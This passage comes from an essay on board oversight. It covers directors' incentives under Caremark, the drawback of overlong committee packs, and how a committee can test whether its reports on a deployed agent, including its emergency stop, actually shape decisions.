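These duties give directors mixed incentives. A director who receives the adverse conclusion on the emergency stop and does nothing is in a worse legal position than one who never saw it. Some boards might therefore prefer not to receive bad news in writing, although under Caremark they can't safely go without a reporting system.

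### When more reports mean more paper

Directors could receive every document and still learn nothing, which is a serious objection to all this reporting. A 300-page committee pack takes ten hours to read at two minutes a page. A director who skims it may miss the warning about the emergency stop, but the minutes will still record that the committee "noted" it. The Nimrod's safety case was also long and formally complete. Lawyers may welcome a thick file because it helps show that the directors had a reporting system.

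The objection is right about volume, and the committee should drop an old report whenever it adds a new one. But Blue Bell's directors needed the listeria results that their managers already had, and cutting the number of pages they received would not have provided those.

The committee can also check whether its reports have any effect. Its minutes should record what the directors decided because of each one. If two years of reports on the agent have changed no limit, permission or budget, either the agent has had unusually few problems or the directors aren't using the reports. To find out which, the chief audit executive could ask each director to say, without looking at the papers, whether staff could have halted queued payments last August.
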